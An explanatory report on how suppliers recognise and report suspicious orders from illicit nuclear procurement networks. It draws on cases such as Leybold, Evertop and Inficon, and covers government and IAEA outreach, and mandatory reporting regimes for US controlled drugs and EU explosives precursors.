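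## How does a company recognise a suspicious order?

On 14 October 2006, a trading company sent identical enquiries about vacuum pumps and repair kits to a large European manufacturer's sales agents in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Another of the manufacturer's European agents received the same enquiry five days later. The sender was suspected of buying for Pakistan's secret nuclear programme. Export controls often don't cover the models that such buyers request, but the manufacturer recognised the enquiries as suspicious, turned them down and notified the authorities. Albright, Brannan and Scheel (2009) explained how the company recognised them, without naming it, in *Detecting the Barrage Approach to Illicit Procurement*, a paper for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group.

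### From the sales desk to the control office

A sales agent is usually the first to read an enquiry and has an incentive to quote a price. At this manufacturer, agents forward suspicious enquiries to a single export control office at headquarters, which records the enquiries in a database and trains staff to recognise suspicious ones.

The training matters because agents can't suspect a use they have never heard of. In the 1980s Leybold, a German maker of vacuum equipment, sold Iraq two electron beam welders that inspectors later linked to its centrifuge programme. Leybold told Albright and Gray (*Building a Corporate Nonproliferation Ethic*, 1993) that the staff involved had not known such welders were used to make centrifuges. That is plausible, since Iraqi officials who visited Leybold in 1982 to ask about welders hid their real interest. But according to *Creation of Leybold's Internal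 Compliance System* (Albright, 2002), an Iraqi trip report makes clear that Leybold officials knew Iraq wanted a foundry to make uranium metal for nuclear weapons. Leybold denied knowingly supplying any weapons programme, and Iraq did not buy the foundry from it.

The company next compares the buyer's name with government lists. The most important US list for exporters is the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign parties that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence. BIS also points exporters to the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the lists of the Commerce, State and Treasury departments in one file.

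Checking a buyer's name against government lists is easy, but it fails if the buyer is new or the government is slow to list it. In *Iranian Entities' Illicit Military Procurement Networks*, Albright, Brannan and Scheel (2009) described four Dubai companies that shared an address and the same two managers and allegedly bought American electronics for Iran. One of them told a supplier that it had changed its name. The US government reportedly knew about the group's main company, Mayrow, by March 2005. It restricted the core members in 2006 and put 108 associated parties on the Entity List only in September 2008. A supplier that checked every name in 2005 would probably have found nothing. In *Illicit Trade Networks*, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2020) complained that companies rely too much on name-matching software and said that it takes people to identify a scheme.

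Companies can check orders for red flags, of which the Bureau of Industry and Security now lists nearly thirty. A customer may want a product without understanding how it performs, or offer cash for an expensive item that buyers normally finance. The delivery address may belong to a freight forwarder, a firm that only arranges transport. Some newer flags concern the chip industry, such as a new customer whose senior managers or lead engineers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. SECO, the Swiss economic affairs secretariat, warns sellers of machine tools about customers willing to pay far above the market price, as Pakistan's agents did in the 1970s.

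The pattern of enquiries can also be a red flag. On the day of the first enquiry, the same trading company asked the vacuum manufacturer's German office about a different set of pumps and kits. Two days later, a company in Dubai sent the same request for that second set to the German office and to an agent in Singapore. About two weeks after that, the trading company asked the German office again. Staff at headquarters could see that two companies in different countries wanted exactly the same things, which suggested that they had the same customer. The staff paid less attention to the pumps than to who was asking, whether the buyer had named an end user, and how often the request had turned up elsewhere.

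If doubts remain, the company questions the buyer. Leybold set up a control office in 1991, after years of bad publicity, and required a form at each stage of a sale, from quotation to shipment. One form had 26 questions. Staff had to establish whether an intermediary was involved, whether the equipment would stand in a high-security area, and whether the customer would keep Leybold's people out of other parts of the plant. Some of these questions are hard for a buyer to answer falsely if the supplier will later send an engineer to install the machine.

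A buyer may name a false end user. In 2007 a company in New Jersey received orders for the same model of tilt sensor from a buyer in Malaysia and then from one in Britain. Each named a local university as the destination, but according to the indictment both were buying for the same firm in Tehran. Contacting the universities might have exposed the lie. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues advise suppliers to refuse any sale in which a trading company won't name the end user. Trading companies often resist naming their customer because they fear the supplier will then sell to that customer directly.

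Finally, the company has to make the sale, refuse it, report it, or both refuse and report it. At Leybold, the shipping department needed the control office's signature to release anything, even to a customer in Germany. Sensitive shipments also needed the chief executive's approval. By 1993 the office had handled about 3,500 cases and had refused some sales that the German government was willing to license. Its record of refusals proved useful when an Indian request it had turned down came back from a trading company in Bangkok, and later from a firm in Moscow. Leybold refused both.

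The vacuum manufacturer's two suspicious customers were still looking for similar goods in 2007 and 2008, even after the company had refused and reported their orders.

### Why most alarms are false

Albright, Brannan and Scheel estimate that fewer than one in a thousand enquiries the vacuum manufacturer received were illicit. The true share could be higher, because nobody can count the illicit enquiries that the company failed to recognise. But even if it were much higher, the control office would still be searching for a few dishonest buyers among many honest ones.

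When illicit enquiries are rare, even a good screen can flag mostly innocent ones. Suppose a company receives 100,000 enquiries a year, of which 100 are illicit. Its screen catches 80 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999. The control office now has 1,079 flagged enquiries, of which only about 7% are illicit. The screen is 80 times as likely to flag an illicit enquiry as an innocent one, but innocent enquiries outnumber illicit ones by 999 to 1. If 50 of the 100,000 enquiries were illicit, only about 4% of flags would be correct.

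A second review can greatly increase the share of flags that are right. Suppose a specialist questions every flagged buyer, keeps the flag on 90% of the illicit enquiries and clears 95% of the innocent ones. That leaves 72 illicit enquiries and about 50 innocent ones, so 59% of the remaining flags are right. However, the specialist also clears eight illicit enquiries, in addition to the 20 that the first screen missed. The specialist has to learn something new from the buyer, because a colleague who only rereads the same form will tend to repeat the same mistakes.

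A hint from the government works differently, because the company then knows before screening which enquiries are more likely to be illicit. Suppose officials warn the company about a trading firm that sends 40 enquiries a year, half of them illicit. The original screen flags 16 of the 20 illicit enquiries and almost none of the others.

| Illustrative case | Illicit enquiries flagged | Innocent enquiries flagged | Share of flags that are right |
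|---|---|---|---|
| First screen, all 100,000 enquiries | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| After a second review of those flags | 72 | 50 | 59% |
| First screen, 40 enquiries from a buyer the government has warned about | 16 | Fewer than 1 | 99% |

The hint also gives the company less reason to trust a clean result. Four illicit enquiries from the trading firm still pass the screen, along with about 20 innocent ones, so roughly one in six of those that pass is illicit. A company with such a hint should examine everything the buyer sends, whether or not the screen flags it.

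In 2018, US customs officers told the Commerce Department about a planned shipment of 58 gallons of photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical for printing circuits on chips, to a state-owned electronics company in Nanjing that works on military systems. The photoresist went back to its manufacturer in Rhode Island. The buyer then asked for 94 gallons for a different Chinese company, and the manufacturer found the request suspicious and reported it, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The resulting inquiry uncovered an effort to hide the end user. The manufacturer might not have suspected the second order if the first shipment had not been returned.

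Companies can't count on getting such hints. Leybold found that neither Germany nor the United States had a central database of front companies, and that much of what the two governments did know was classified. A control office that hears nothing from government officials has to work with the 7%.

### A tip about Kakavand, and a warning that stayed in Taiwan

In October 2007 US authorities began investigating Evertop Services, a company in Kuala Lumpur, after a tip from an American company. Majid Kakavand, an Iranian engineer, and two associates allegedly ran Evertop from Iran. *Middleman Arrested for Allegedly Directing Malaysia-Based Iranian Illicit Procurement Scheme* (Albright, Brannan and Stricker, 2010) describes at least 30 alleged shipments of American electronics, worth nearly $1.2 million, through Malaysia to Iranian military suppliers between 2006 and 2008.

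Most of the sellers seem to have noticed nothing suspicious. Evertop signed certificates promising not to send the goods on to embargoed countries, and most of the parts were ordinary, such as capacitors and resistors. One New Jersey company shipped its order to "Evertop K Line" without applying for a licence, since the items didn't need one for Malaysia. An internet search would have shown that K Line is a large freight forwarder. US immigration and customs investigators had already looked into a tip in 2006 that Kakavand was trying to buy military radios, but Evertop's suppliers probably had no way of knowing that.

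It is unclear who gave the tip that opened the 2007 investigation. Albright, Brannan and Stricker suggest it may have been a company in Morgan Hill, California, which Evertop had asked for 85 pressure sensors that August. The company shipped the sensors in November, and they went on to Tehran. If it was the source of the tip, it sold them despite its suspicions, possibly at the investigators' request.

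The investigation did lead to further action. In July 2008 officials seized 2,500 inductors, another electronic component, from an American freight forwarder before they could leave for Malaysia. That November a New Jersey company told the BIS agent on the case that its representative in Australia had received enquiries from Evertop. The representative had no authority over US exports but had passed the enquiries on.

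French police arrested Kakavand at a Paris airport in March 2009. A French court refused to extradite him in May 2010, partly because France's armaments directorate had reported that the parts were not dual-use, according to Associated Press' *French court rules against extradition of Iranian engineer accused by US*. He went home to Iran. The directorate's view helps to explain why so few sellers were suspicious. The goods gave them little reason for concern, so they would have had to notice something wrong with the buyer.

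The Swiss company Inficon, by contrast, did find its order suspicious. In early 2009 its agent in Taiwan, Heli-Ocean Technology, ordered 108 pressure transducers for a Chinese company called Roc-Master. These gauges have many industrial uses, but a centrifuge normally needs one too. An investigation published in the Taipei Times found that Inficon reported the transaction to SECO before shipping, because customers rarely wanted a hundred gauges at once. Inficon had a certificate naming a Chinese end user. SECO later said the sale had not needed a licence, because the exporter did not know the goods were going to Iran.

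Heli-Ocean had reason to think they were. After it placed the order with Inficon, Roc-Master sent it a revised purchase order, backdated to January, with delivery to Tehran airport and a price almost $33,500 higher. On 18 February Roc-Master assured Heli-Ocean by email that the gauges were not for Iran's nuclear industry, and mentioned that Chinese law barred their shipment from China to Iran. The gauges left Switzerland about 6 March, so Heli-Ocean had more than two weeks to warn Inficon, but it did not. It sent the gauges on to Iran that month, as Iran Watch's *Iran Procures Swiss-Made Pressure Transducers Via Chinese, Taiwanese Firms* (2010) also records.

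Inficon's chief executive said the company would never have made the sale if it had known who the real customer was, and SECO said Switzerland would not have licensed it, so one forwarded email would probably have stopped the shipment. Heli-Ocean's owner insisted he had done nothing wrong, and a Taiwanese official said the company had broken no law because the gauges were not on Taiwan's control list. But three experts who examined the specifications for the investigation said the gauges were on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list.

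Since 2016, Switzerland has required applicants for licences to export controlled goods to prove that they have reliable internal controls, according to a guide by SECO. But Inficon's controls had worked as far as they could. Its staff had been worried by the large order and had reported it. Another company had the missing information and stood to lose the sale by passing it on.

Owning the local sales office doesn't solve this problem if someone there is dishonest. MKS, the American company that makes most of the world's other transducers of this type, had its own Chinese subsidiary. *Chinese citizen's involvement in the supply of MKS pressure transducers to Iran* (Stewart, Stricker and Albright, 2014) examines a scheme that ran through that subsidiary. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues count 1,185 transducers that left the United States in this way between April 2009 and March 2011, about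 eleven times the Inficon order.

### What it means to "know"

SECO's decision depended on what the exporter was aware of, as do many US rules, including the one that covered the steel bars Arshad Pervez wanted from Carpenter. Under BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, an exporter has "knowledge" of a fact if it is certain of it or has "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that the exporter consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided learning them.

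This standard has been in the export rules since 1996 and resembles the one in the US law against foreign bribery, where it applies to bribes paid through agents, as NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog explains. BIS proposed amending the definition in October 2004 (Federal Register, 2004), but the current text is the same as it was before the proposal.

The definition puts no number on "high probability". In the illustrative calculation, an enquiry with a single flag has a 7% chance of being illicit. That is not a high probability, so a software alarm alone does not mean the company "knows" of a diversion. But the company must then question the buyer, and the answers may raise the probability considerably. If they fail to explain the flag and the company sells anyway, BIS warns that it may have had "knowledge" and so may have broken the law. A court would have to decide whether 59% is enough,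 and it would look at emails and order forms rather than percentages.

BIS says that "self-blinding", a policy of avoiding "bad" information, doesn't protect a company from liability and usually counts as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case. What one employee knows can also count as the company's knowledge. If a clerk in a branch office hears that some pumps are going to an enrichment laboratory, the company may be liable even if no manager finds out. BIS adds that failing to set up procedures for getting such information to senior staff could itself be a form of self-blinding. A central control office is therefore a legal precaution as well as a way of spotting suspicious buyers.

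The rule is aimed at deliberate ignorance, but when there is no red flag, a seller does not have to ask further questions, even if asking might expose a lie and lose it the sale.

BIS has somewhat reduced this leeway for AI chips. One of its newer red flags is an order that leaves the ultimate owner or user of the goods uncertain. It applies particularly to advanced computing items, because their sellers would typically know who the user is. A chip supplier whose distributor won't name the customer therefore has a red flag that it must resolve before going ahead with the sale.

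## How do governments and the IAEA get companies to report?

In an outreach programme, officials tell companies which goods and buyers to watch for and ask them to report suspicious orders. The guidance helps a company's control office, which would otherwise have to work through flags that are mostly false. Officials learn about enquiries that companies turned down, which they would never hear of without the reports. Where the law doesn't require companies to report, officials have to persuade them to do so.

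### What each side holds back

Officials can easily tell a pump maker that enrichment plants need vacuum pumps. The name of a trading company that is buying them would be more useful, but officials may have learned it from an informant or an intercepted message, and sharing it could expose that source. If they give the name to fifty sales offices, somebody may warn the buyer, who can then set up a new front company. If the officials are wrong, an honest trader loses its suppliers without finding out why. In a discussion reported by the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2016), participants noted that governments often hold confidential information that would be extremely useful to outside researchers for analysis and outreach.

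Companies also want to protect commercial secrets, since an enquiry can reveal what a customer plans to build and the reply reveals what the supplier charges. Fear of prosecution is harder to address than concerns about confidentiality, because the agency that invites a tip may also punish violations.

The incentives that officials offer give companies good reason to attend outreach events and learn the rules, but much less reason to report a suspicious buyer. In *Lessons Learned from Industry Engagement in Export Controls* (Dorawa and Wallace, 2023), six specialists who had worked on US training programmes described why companies attend. Some governments give attendees faster access to licensing officials. Large firms such as Westinghouse and General Electric come to tell the others that they will only do business with companies that comply. BIS also warns companies through an annual report,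 "Don't Let This Happen to You!", which names violators and their penalties. That list might well discourage a company from reporting if it half suspects it has already shipped something it shouldn't have.

### Letters, seminars and visits

BIS can be most specific when it writes to a company about a particular party. Its July 2024 guidance describes several kinds of letter. A "supplier list" letter names foreign parties that have sent sensitive goods to destinations of concern, such as Russia. A "red flag" letter warns a company that one of its customers may have diverted goods. In a "Project Guardian" request, BIS asks a company to look out for certain items or buyers and to tell it if they appear. An "is informed" letter imposes a licence requirement on the sales it describes.

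A company that has received a red flag letter can no longer claim it had no reason to doubt the customer, so it legally has to resolve that doubt before selling to them again. This may make companies wary of asking BIS about a customer in the first place.

Most outreach is less targeted. Dorawa and Wallace report that BIS took part in more than 147 outreach activities in 2020, a total that includes meetings, conferences, trade shows and individual visits. Since 2012, BIS has also held an annual seminar for companies, officials and academics with two partner programmes, one run by the State Department and one by the Energy Department's nuclear security agency. The 2022 seminar took place in Singapore. Abroad, the three programmes mostly help governments write their rules and prepare briefings for their own companies, an approach known as "train the trainer". They seldom approach individual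 foreign companies directly.

Japan's Asian Export Control Seminar also works mainly through other countries' officials. About 230 people in charge of export control, from 33 countries, attended in February 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Training on this scale is a cheap way to reach places where nobody has briefed companies before, but officials will not name suspected front companies to such a large audience.

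Visits to companies allow more candid discussion. The US Customs Service started Project Shield America in December 2001, and Homeland Security Investigations, the main investigative arm of the Department of Homeland Security, later took it over. Its agents visit manufacturers and distributors, explain the export rules, describe what foreign buyers are seeking and ask firms to report suspicious approaches. FBI agents make similar visits as part of their counterintelligence work. In the Netherlands, the civilian and military intelligence services have a joint counter-proliferation unit that talks to companies. Britain's security service, MI5, has advised firms on the same threat, and Japanese police brief firms about attempts to obtain sensitive technology. German officials have long sent exporters confidential early-warning letters about current procurement attempts. These letters reach many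 firms quickly, but officials can safely include less information when more firms receive them.

After the Matrix Churchill prosecution, a company has good reason to ask which agency its visitor works for.

### The IAEA's trade analysts

The IAEA has a harder task than any of these agencies because it has no authority over companies and depends on governments to introduce it to them. Its inspectors check what states declare about their nuclear material and facilities, but a state with a secret programme won't declare it. Tarvainen adds that a state may not know about everything on its territory, for instance in free-trade zones with few controls. Before Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, the agency had picked up weak indications there but did not know whether they mattered.

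In November 2004 the IAEA set up a Nuclear Trade and Technology Analysis Unit in its Department of Safeguards, which runs the inspections. The unit brings together everything the agency knows about procurement networks. It investigates known networks, looks for unknown ones, and keeps records so that knowledge isn't lost when staff leave. From 2005 the General Conference, the annual meeting of the agency's member states, repeatedly invited all states to help with this work.

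The IAEA launched its procurement outreach programme in 2006. By the end of 2007 it had contacted some 20 states, one at a time, and asked them to provide information voluntarily. By 2009 several were passing on export denials, as well as enquiries that their companies had received but not fulfilled. The agency had promised these states a high degree of confidentiality. The denials were valuable because the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not regularly share its own denial data with the IAEA.

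Governments that take part share the details of the original enquiries with the IAEA. Marinova (2014), in *Analysis of Nuclear Relevant Information on International Procurement and Industrial Activities*, described "complete and original primary details" of enquiries that had reached expert suppliers and might not have declared the true end use. A summary such as "a Dubai firm asked for forty pumps" leaves out the telephone number, the odd phrasing and the exact specification, which an analyst could match with an enquiry to a supplier in another country. A national authority sees only what its own companies report, so the IAEA may be the first to notice that one buyer has written to suppliers in Germany, Japan and the United States.

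A buyer's enquiry can also help inspectors decide where to look. In a paper for its governing board, the IAEA (2014) explained how it works out the technically plausible ways a state could obtain material for a bomb. Its example is a state with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. The state could take uranium from the plant, make it into targets in a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor to produce plutonium, and separate the plutonium in another secret facility. The agency then aims to detect each step. If such a state's buyers had been asking European firms for equipment suited to separating plutonium, the last step would deserve more attention.

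But an enquiry is hard to verify. The IAEA says it validates the information it uses about a state's nuclear capabilities, and a refused order leaves no goods to find. The agency could ask the state about the order, but a question specific enough to be useful might reveal which supplier had reported it.

### A request to every member state

The secretariat, the IAEA's permanent staff, did not want to go on asking states one by one. It put a proposal to Committee 25, which the board had created in 2005 to advise on how to strengthen inspections. Under the proposal, the board would have asked all member states to voluntarily provide information on exports of specified equipment and non-nuclear material, procurement enquiries and export denials, as well as relevant information from commercial suppliers. According to Tarvainen, the committee was "not able to adopt any specific recommendations".

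He doesn't explain why, but his wording suggests a deadlock over more than trade data. The proposal would have imposed no legal duty, so an objection to new obligations can't be the whole explanation, although a board request puts some pressure on a state even when compliance is voluntary. States whose buyers were likely to appear in the reports would have had an obvious reason to resist, and exporting states may have worried about their companies' secrets.

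Later disputes suggest that some members disliked the idea of an inspectorate that gathers intelligence. When the agency moved towards planning inspections around everything it knew about a state, some governments questioned whether it could collect, manage and vet all the data this would require (Carnegie Endowment, 2014). Russia was especially active in questioning the new approach at board meetings from 2012. These disputes came years after the committee's failure and concerned a much broader plan, so they don't establish why the earlier proposal failed.

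Without a general request, the IAEA heard only from states willing to talk to it, and those were unlikely to be the states where diversion was easiest.

### From company visits to trade databases

By 2012 more states had joined the outreach programme. According to the IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2012–2013*, a planning document, most of the information came from companies, but the number of companies taking part had not grown as fast as the number of states. Evidently, after a government agreed to cooperate, somebody still had to persuade its companies to take part.

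The programme had also concentrated on states that made nuclear-related goods and had good export controls. It did not yet cover trading hubs, which make few such goods but handle much of the trade in them. This was a serious gap, because Khan's network ran its Libyan business through Dubai, Evertop, in Kuala Lumpur, bought American electronics, and the distributor that knew the Swiss pressure gauges were going to Iran was in Taiwan. The agency planned to have a strategy for the hubs by June 2013.

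The IAEA was still looking for a secure way for companies, governments and its own staff to communicate, which a programme that promises confidentiality needs. Money was also a problem. In 2010 the agency had asked eleven states, among them Brazil, China, Japan and South Africa, to support the collection of trade information, partly to pay for dedicated contacts and national outreach. All eleven requests were still open when it drew up its 2012–13 plan. Hungary, one of the eleven, seems to have agreed later, because a Hungarian project with the same title appears in the agency's 2020–21 plan.

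The agency knew it was asking for a lot and giving little back. It considered having its trade analysts help states develop their own compliance programmes, so that states would get some direct benefit from cooperating. It also decided to replace its ageing database of procurement attempts with software from the American company Palantir.

Enquiries were still arriving in October 2014, when Marinova described them at an IAEA conference. After that, the programme is hard to trace. The 2012–13 plan had a separate project for detecting proliferation through trade. The IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2020–2021* (2020) instead covers trade and procurement data under a general information analysis project, along with scientific papers, news and video. Most of the work planned in that chapter involves databases and software, including a tool that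 matches nuclear-related goods to customs codes. Analysts still toured manufacturers, but the tours were for training.

The chapter doesn't mention the outreach programme by name, but this is only weak evidence that the programme had ended, because the agency had promised to keep its sources confidential. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* gives a similar impression of the work. The analyst it describes compares states' declarations with industry websites, public trade records and information from the agency's own technical assistance projects, looking for mismatches in quantities, dates, addresses and names. The agency can then question the state or send inspectors. Analysts also investigate goods such as pressure transducers and carbon fibre case by case.

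Collecting such records takes fewer resources than making confidential enquiries, and the agency doesn't need to win a company's trust to read them. The 2020–21 plan describes limited resources as the main challenge for the agency's information analysts, so a shift towards public data would make sense. But trade statistics can't show failed attempts to buy goods, which the outreach programme was meant to uncover.

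### Project Alpha

In 2011 the British government funded Project Alpha at King's College London to do some of this work. According to the Arms Control Association, it did so partly because even full compliance with export rules did not always stop goods from reaching countries under sanctions. Buyers adapted to the rules and deceived sellers who were following them.

Unlike an agency, a university can't prosecute anyone, so a company can describe an embarrassing sale to a researcher without talking to the people who might fine it. In a talk published by IDSA, an Indian research institute, about three years after the project's launch, its principal investigator said that British companies usually helped when the government asked. Some also had unused information, such as the identities and methods of suspected buyers.

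Alpha turned such experience into case studies for other companies. One covered MKS, whose pressure transducers had been diverted through China. MKS responded with a supply-chain system it called "controlled delivery", which Alpha presented as a model. Another case study covered the British arm of the electronics company Rakon, which buyers for Iran's missile programme had targeted.

The researchers also ran workshops in Britain for the nuclear, carbon fibre and electronics industries, and in the Chinese cities of Dalian and Qingdao, where Chinese officials explained their own export rules. Many small Chinese firms act as distributors for Western manufacturers, and those far from Beijing often knew little about nonproliferation. The IAEA had wanted to do similar outreach in trading hubs. However, two or three workshops could reach only a tiny fraction of the exporters, which the speaker said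 numbered in the thousands.

King's College London's *Open invitation to participate in the partners against proliferation initiative* (2014) describes a voluntary partnership for companies that wanted a longer commitment. Members worked towards a set of good practices, showed one another how they were doing it, and agreed to encourage their suppliers to comply. The British government had drafted the practices with help from Alpha, companies and other governments, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group published them, according to King's College London's *NSG publishes good practice guidance*. The practices begin with checks on customers and business partners.

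Outside researchers can't check their conclusions against secret files, and Alpha sometimes had to correct itself. In September 2014 Iran's nuclear agency exhibited foreign equipment that it said had been sabotaged, and Alpha studied the exhibits for clues to what Iran was buying and how. But its first report mistook an older photograph for a new one and described what were probably centrifugal separators as pumps, according to the correction in King's College London's *Sabotage?* (2014). A pump maker using the first version might have looked for the wrong equipment.

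Alpha hoped to get more of its funding from industry by selling training. It closed in early 2020, when Ian Stewart, who had run it day to day from the start, left for another research centre, according to the archive entry *Project Alpha* (2022). Companies that had come to trust Alpha would have had to build that trust again with someone else.

### Does outreach produce useful reports?

The published evidence is thin. BIS's 147 activities, the 230 people at the Japanese seminar and the IAEA's 20 states all measure effort, and officials could hold twice as many seminars without receiving any more reports.

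The IAEA came closer to measuring results. Its 2012–13 plan cites the "increased success" of the outreach programme and growing use of trade analysis in the agency's assessments of states. It defines the return on outreach as the average volume of data received per company visit, and forecasts that this would improve. However, the agency wrote the plan to attract support from member states, so it had a strong reason to present the programme favourably. Volume is also a poor guide to usefulness. In the previous section's illustrative calculation, a company that forwarded every flagged enquiry would send officials almost nine times as many reports as one that questioned the buyers first, but a far smaller share of them would concern illicit buyers.

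Individual cases are more persuasive, but few connect a report to earlier outreach. The Commerce Department had written to Carpenter about maraging steel before Arshad Pervez approached the company, and the Rhode Island photoresist maker reported a second suspicious order after officials had stopped the first. The government's contact probably helped in both cases. But a man who walked in and asked for krytrons alarmed EG&G's staff, and they might have called the authorities without any earlier contact with officials.

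A proper test would compare reports from companies that officials had visited with reports from similar companies they had not. This could still mislead, because sensible officials first visit the companies that dishonest buyers are most likely to approach, and those companies would have more to report anyway. Agencies could avoid this problem by choosing at random which of several equally exposed companies to visit first, and then counting how many reports led to an investigation, a refused licence or a seizure.

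Such a count would still miss part of what the IAEA wanted. An enquiry that looks worthless on its own can become important when a supplier in another country receives the same one, perhaps years later. This is a fair argument for collecting more reports than anyone can use at once, but it is hard for outsiders to check because the agency can't publish its best examples without exposing the companies that supplied them.

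## What happens when the law requires suppliers to report suspicious orders?

US export law mostly lets a supplier turn away a suspicious buyer without telling anyone. By law, however, drug distributors, sellers of chemicals that can be made into bombs, and defence contractors with access to secrets must report. Their experience gives some idea of what a similar duty would do in the trade in controlled technology.

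### Controlled drugs in the United States

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers the companies that make and distribute opioid painkillers and other controlled drugs, as well as the pharmacies that buy them. Diversion often happens through pharmacies that fill illegitimate prescriptions. A distributor must run a system to identify suspicious orders and must report any it finds to DEA. The regulation's examples are orders of unusual size, orders of unusual frequency, and orders that depart substantially from a normal pattern. DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A* (2023) explains that the agency sets no numerical limits, so each company decides what counts as unusual.

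The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, examined the duty in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017). It called the reporting requirement "relatively modest" because a distributor has to supply only basic information, which DEA investigators can combine with reports from the rest of the supply chain. After reporting an order, the distributor must either decline it or investigate, and it may ship only if it determines that the drugs are not likely to be diverted.

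Masters Pharmaceutical sold drugs in bulk to pharmacies across the country. In 2009 it paid $500,000 to settle allegations that it had filled suspicious orders from internet pharmacies without reporting them, and promised to set up a better system. Its new computer program set each customer's limit for a drug at the customer's highest monthly purchase in the previous six months. If a customer went over the limit within 30 days, the program held the latest order. It also held orders that came more often than before or at odd times. Staff then had to call the pharmacy, verify its explanation independently, and obtain a list of everything it had dispensed in the most recent month.

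A rule like this also stops many innocent orders, so the investigation that follows matters more than the initial flag. If an honest pharmacy's monthly purchases of a drug fluctuate at random around a steady average, the latest month will be the highest of seven about one time in seven. A pharmacy that buys ten such drugs, each fluctuating independently, will exceed at least one limit in 79% of months. Pharmacies can also have good reasons for a sudden large order. DEA's *Civil Unrest Q&A Suspicious Order Reporting* discusses pharmacies that have to replace stock after looting.

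DEA found that on hundreds of occasions, Masters' staff neither reported a held order nor took the steps that might have cleared it. They deleted some orders and filled others after reducing them enough that the program no longer flagged them. One Florida pharmacy explained that it needed large amounts of oxycodone because it served two small nursing homes, and nobody at Masters recorded the homes' names or asked how many residents they had. Employees noted that they were filling some orders "with reservation" but did not tell DEA about their doubts. The company's chief compliance officer testified that staff had investigated every held order. DEA did not believe this, and the court, which had to defer to the agency on the facts, found ample support for DEA's conclusions. Masters lost its registration and could no longer sell controlled drugs.

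The judges accepted that deleting or shrinking orders may have limited the flow of oxycodone, but doing so hid the pharmacies' attempts to buy more. Many of the companies approached by nuclear buyers thought that ignoring an order and saying nothing was a fair compromise. A drug distributor that ignores a suspicious order without reporting it breaks the law, even if it ships nothing.

The case also settled how much suspicion requires a report. An administrative judge had found that Masters broke the rule only once, because she thought Masters had to report an order only if the pharmacy was "likely" diverting drugs. DEA's acting head rejected that standard because a suspicion can rest on slight or inconclusive evidence, and the court upheld his decision. This standard is much lower than the "high probability" in the US export rules. A drug distributor would have to report an order even if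 the flag had a 7% chance of being right, as in the earlier illustration, unless it could dispel the suspicion.

### Settlements and a central database

Distributors much larger than Masters also failed to report. In January 2017 McKesson, one of the three biggest, agreed to pay $150 million over suspicious orders it had not reported. In 2022 McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen completed a settlement with state and local governments worth up to $21 billion over 18 years, without admitting wrongdoing. These sums cover much more than missing reports.

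Lawyers for the industry blame the rule. The FDA Law Blog complained that DEA had set out its evolving view of the regulation mainly in conference talks, settlements and individual cases, which left companies unsure what they had to report. McKesson had some grounds for this complaint. Its 2008 settlement with DEA allowed it to ship a potentially suspicious order without reporting it if a detailed review found that the order had a legitimate purpose and was unlikely to be diverted. *The Drug Enforcement Administration's Proposed Two-Option Format for Suspicious Order Reporting*, an article by the law firm Frier Levitt, argues that McKesson could reasonably have concluded that it had to report only orders associated with diversion. DEA later penalised it for failing to report orders of unusual size, pattern and frequency.

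Masters has a weaker excuse because it had built its program around the three examples in the regulation. A clearer rule would hardly have changed the behaviour of employees who deleted the orders the program flagged.

In 2018 Congress wrote the duty into the Controlled Substances Act itself. Distributors had been reporting to their local DEA field office, and the new law also required them to notify the agency's head. According to DEA training slides, they now report to a central database, the Suspicious Orders Reporting System. Central reporting helps when a pharmacy buys from several distributors in different regions, because each may see just a moderately large order, and only someone with all the reports can add them up.

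In return, the 2018 law requires DEA to show distributors how many suppliers a pharmacy has and the total amount of opioids it receives, without naming their competitors. A distributor can then notice when a customer that buys modest amounts from it is buying heavily elsewhere. The 2022 settlement goes further by making the three big distributors pay for an independent clearinghouse that pools data on their deliveries. Sellers of vacuum pumps have no comparable system for seeing what their customers buy from other suppliers.

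### Explosives precursors in the European Union

Homemade bombs are made from ordinary chemicals called explosives precursors, some of which are found in disinfectants, pesticides and nail polish remover. Sellers in the EU have had to report suspicious transactions in these chemicals since September 2014. *Regulation (EU) No 98/2013* (2013) required them to do so "without undue delay".

That duty was already in force when terrorists used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016. Afterwards, the European Commission concluded that the chemicals were still too easy to obtain. Its *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2018) lists weak enforcement by public authorities and insufficient awareness along the supply chain among the causes. A shop assistant who doesn't know that a product is on the list won't think to report its buyer.

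The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), which replaced the old rule in February 2021, is stricter and more specific. A transaction is suspicious if there are reasonable grounds, after weighing all relevant factors, to suspect that the substance is meant for making explosives illegally. Sellers must pay particular attention to customers who:

- seem unclear about the intended use
- seem unfamiliar with that use or can't plausibly explain it
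- want quantities, combinations or concentrations that are uncommon in legitimate use
- won't prove their identity, address or professional status
- insist on unusual payment methods, such as large amounts of cash

A seller must report a transaction within 24 hours of concluding that it is suspicious, giving the reasons for suspicion and, if possible, the customer's identity. Sellers must also report attempted purchases, but they may choose whether to refuse a sale. A customer can therefore leave with the chemicals before the police learn of the purchase, although the report may give the police a name to follow up.

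Online marketplaces must also report suspicious transactions. The European Commission first proposed to exempt marketplaces that only act as intermediaries from having procedures to detect such transactions, according to its *Online marketplaces* (2019). The final law requires both marketplaces and sellers to have these procedures, suited to their business. This is a useful precedent for any trade in which the company that arranges a sale never handles the goods.

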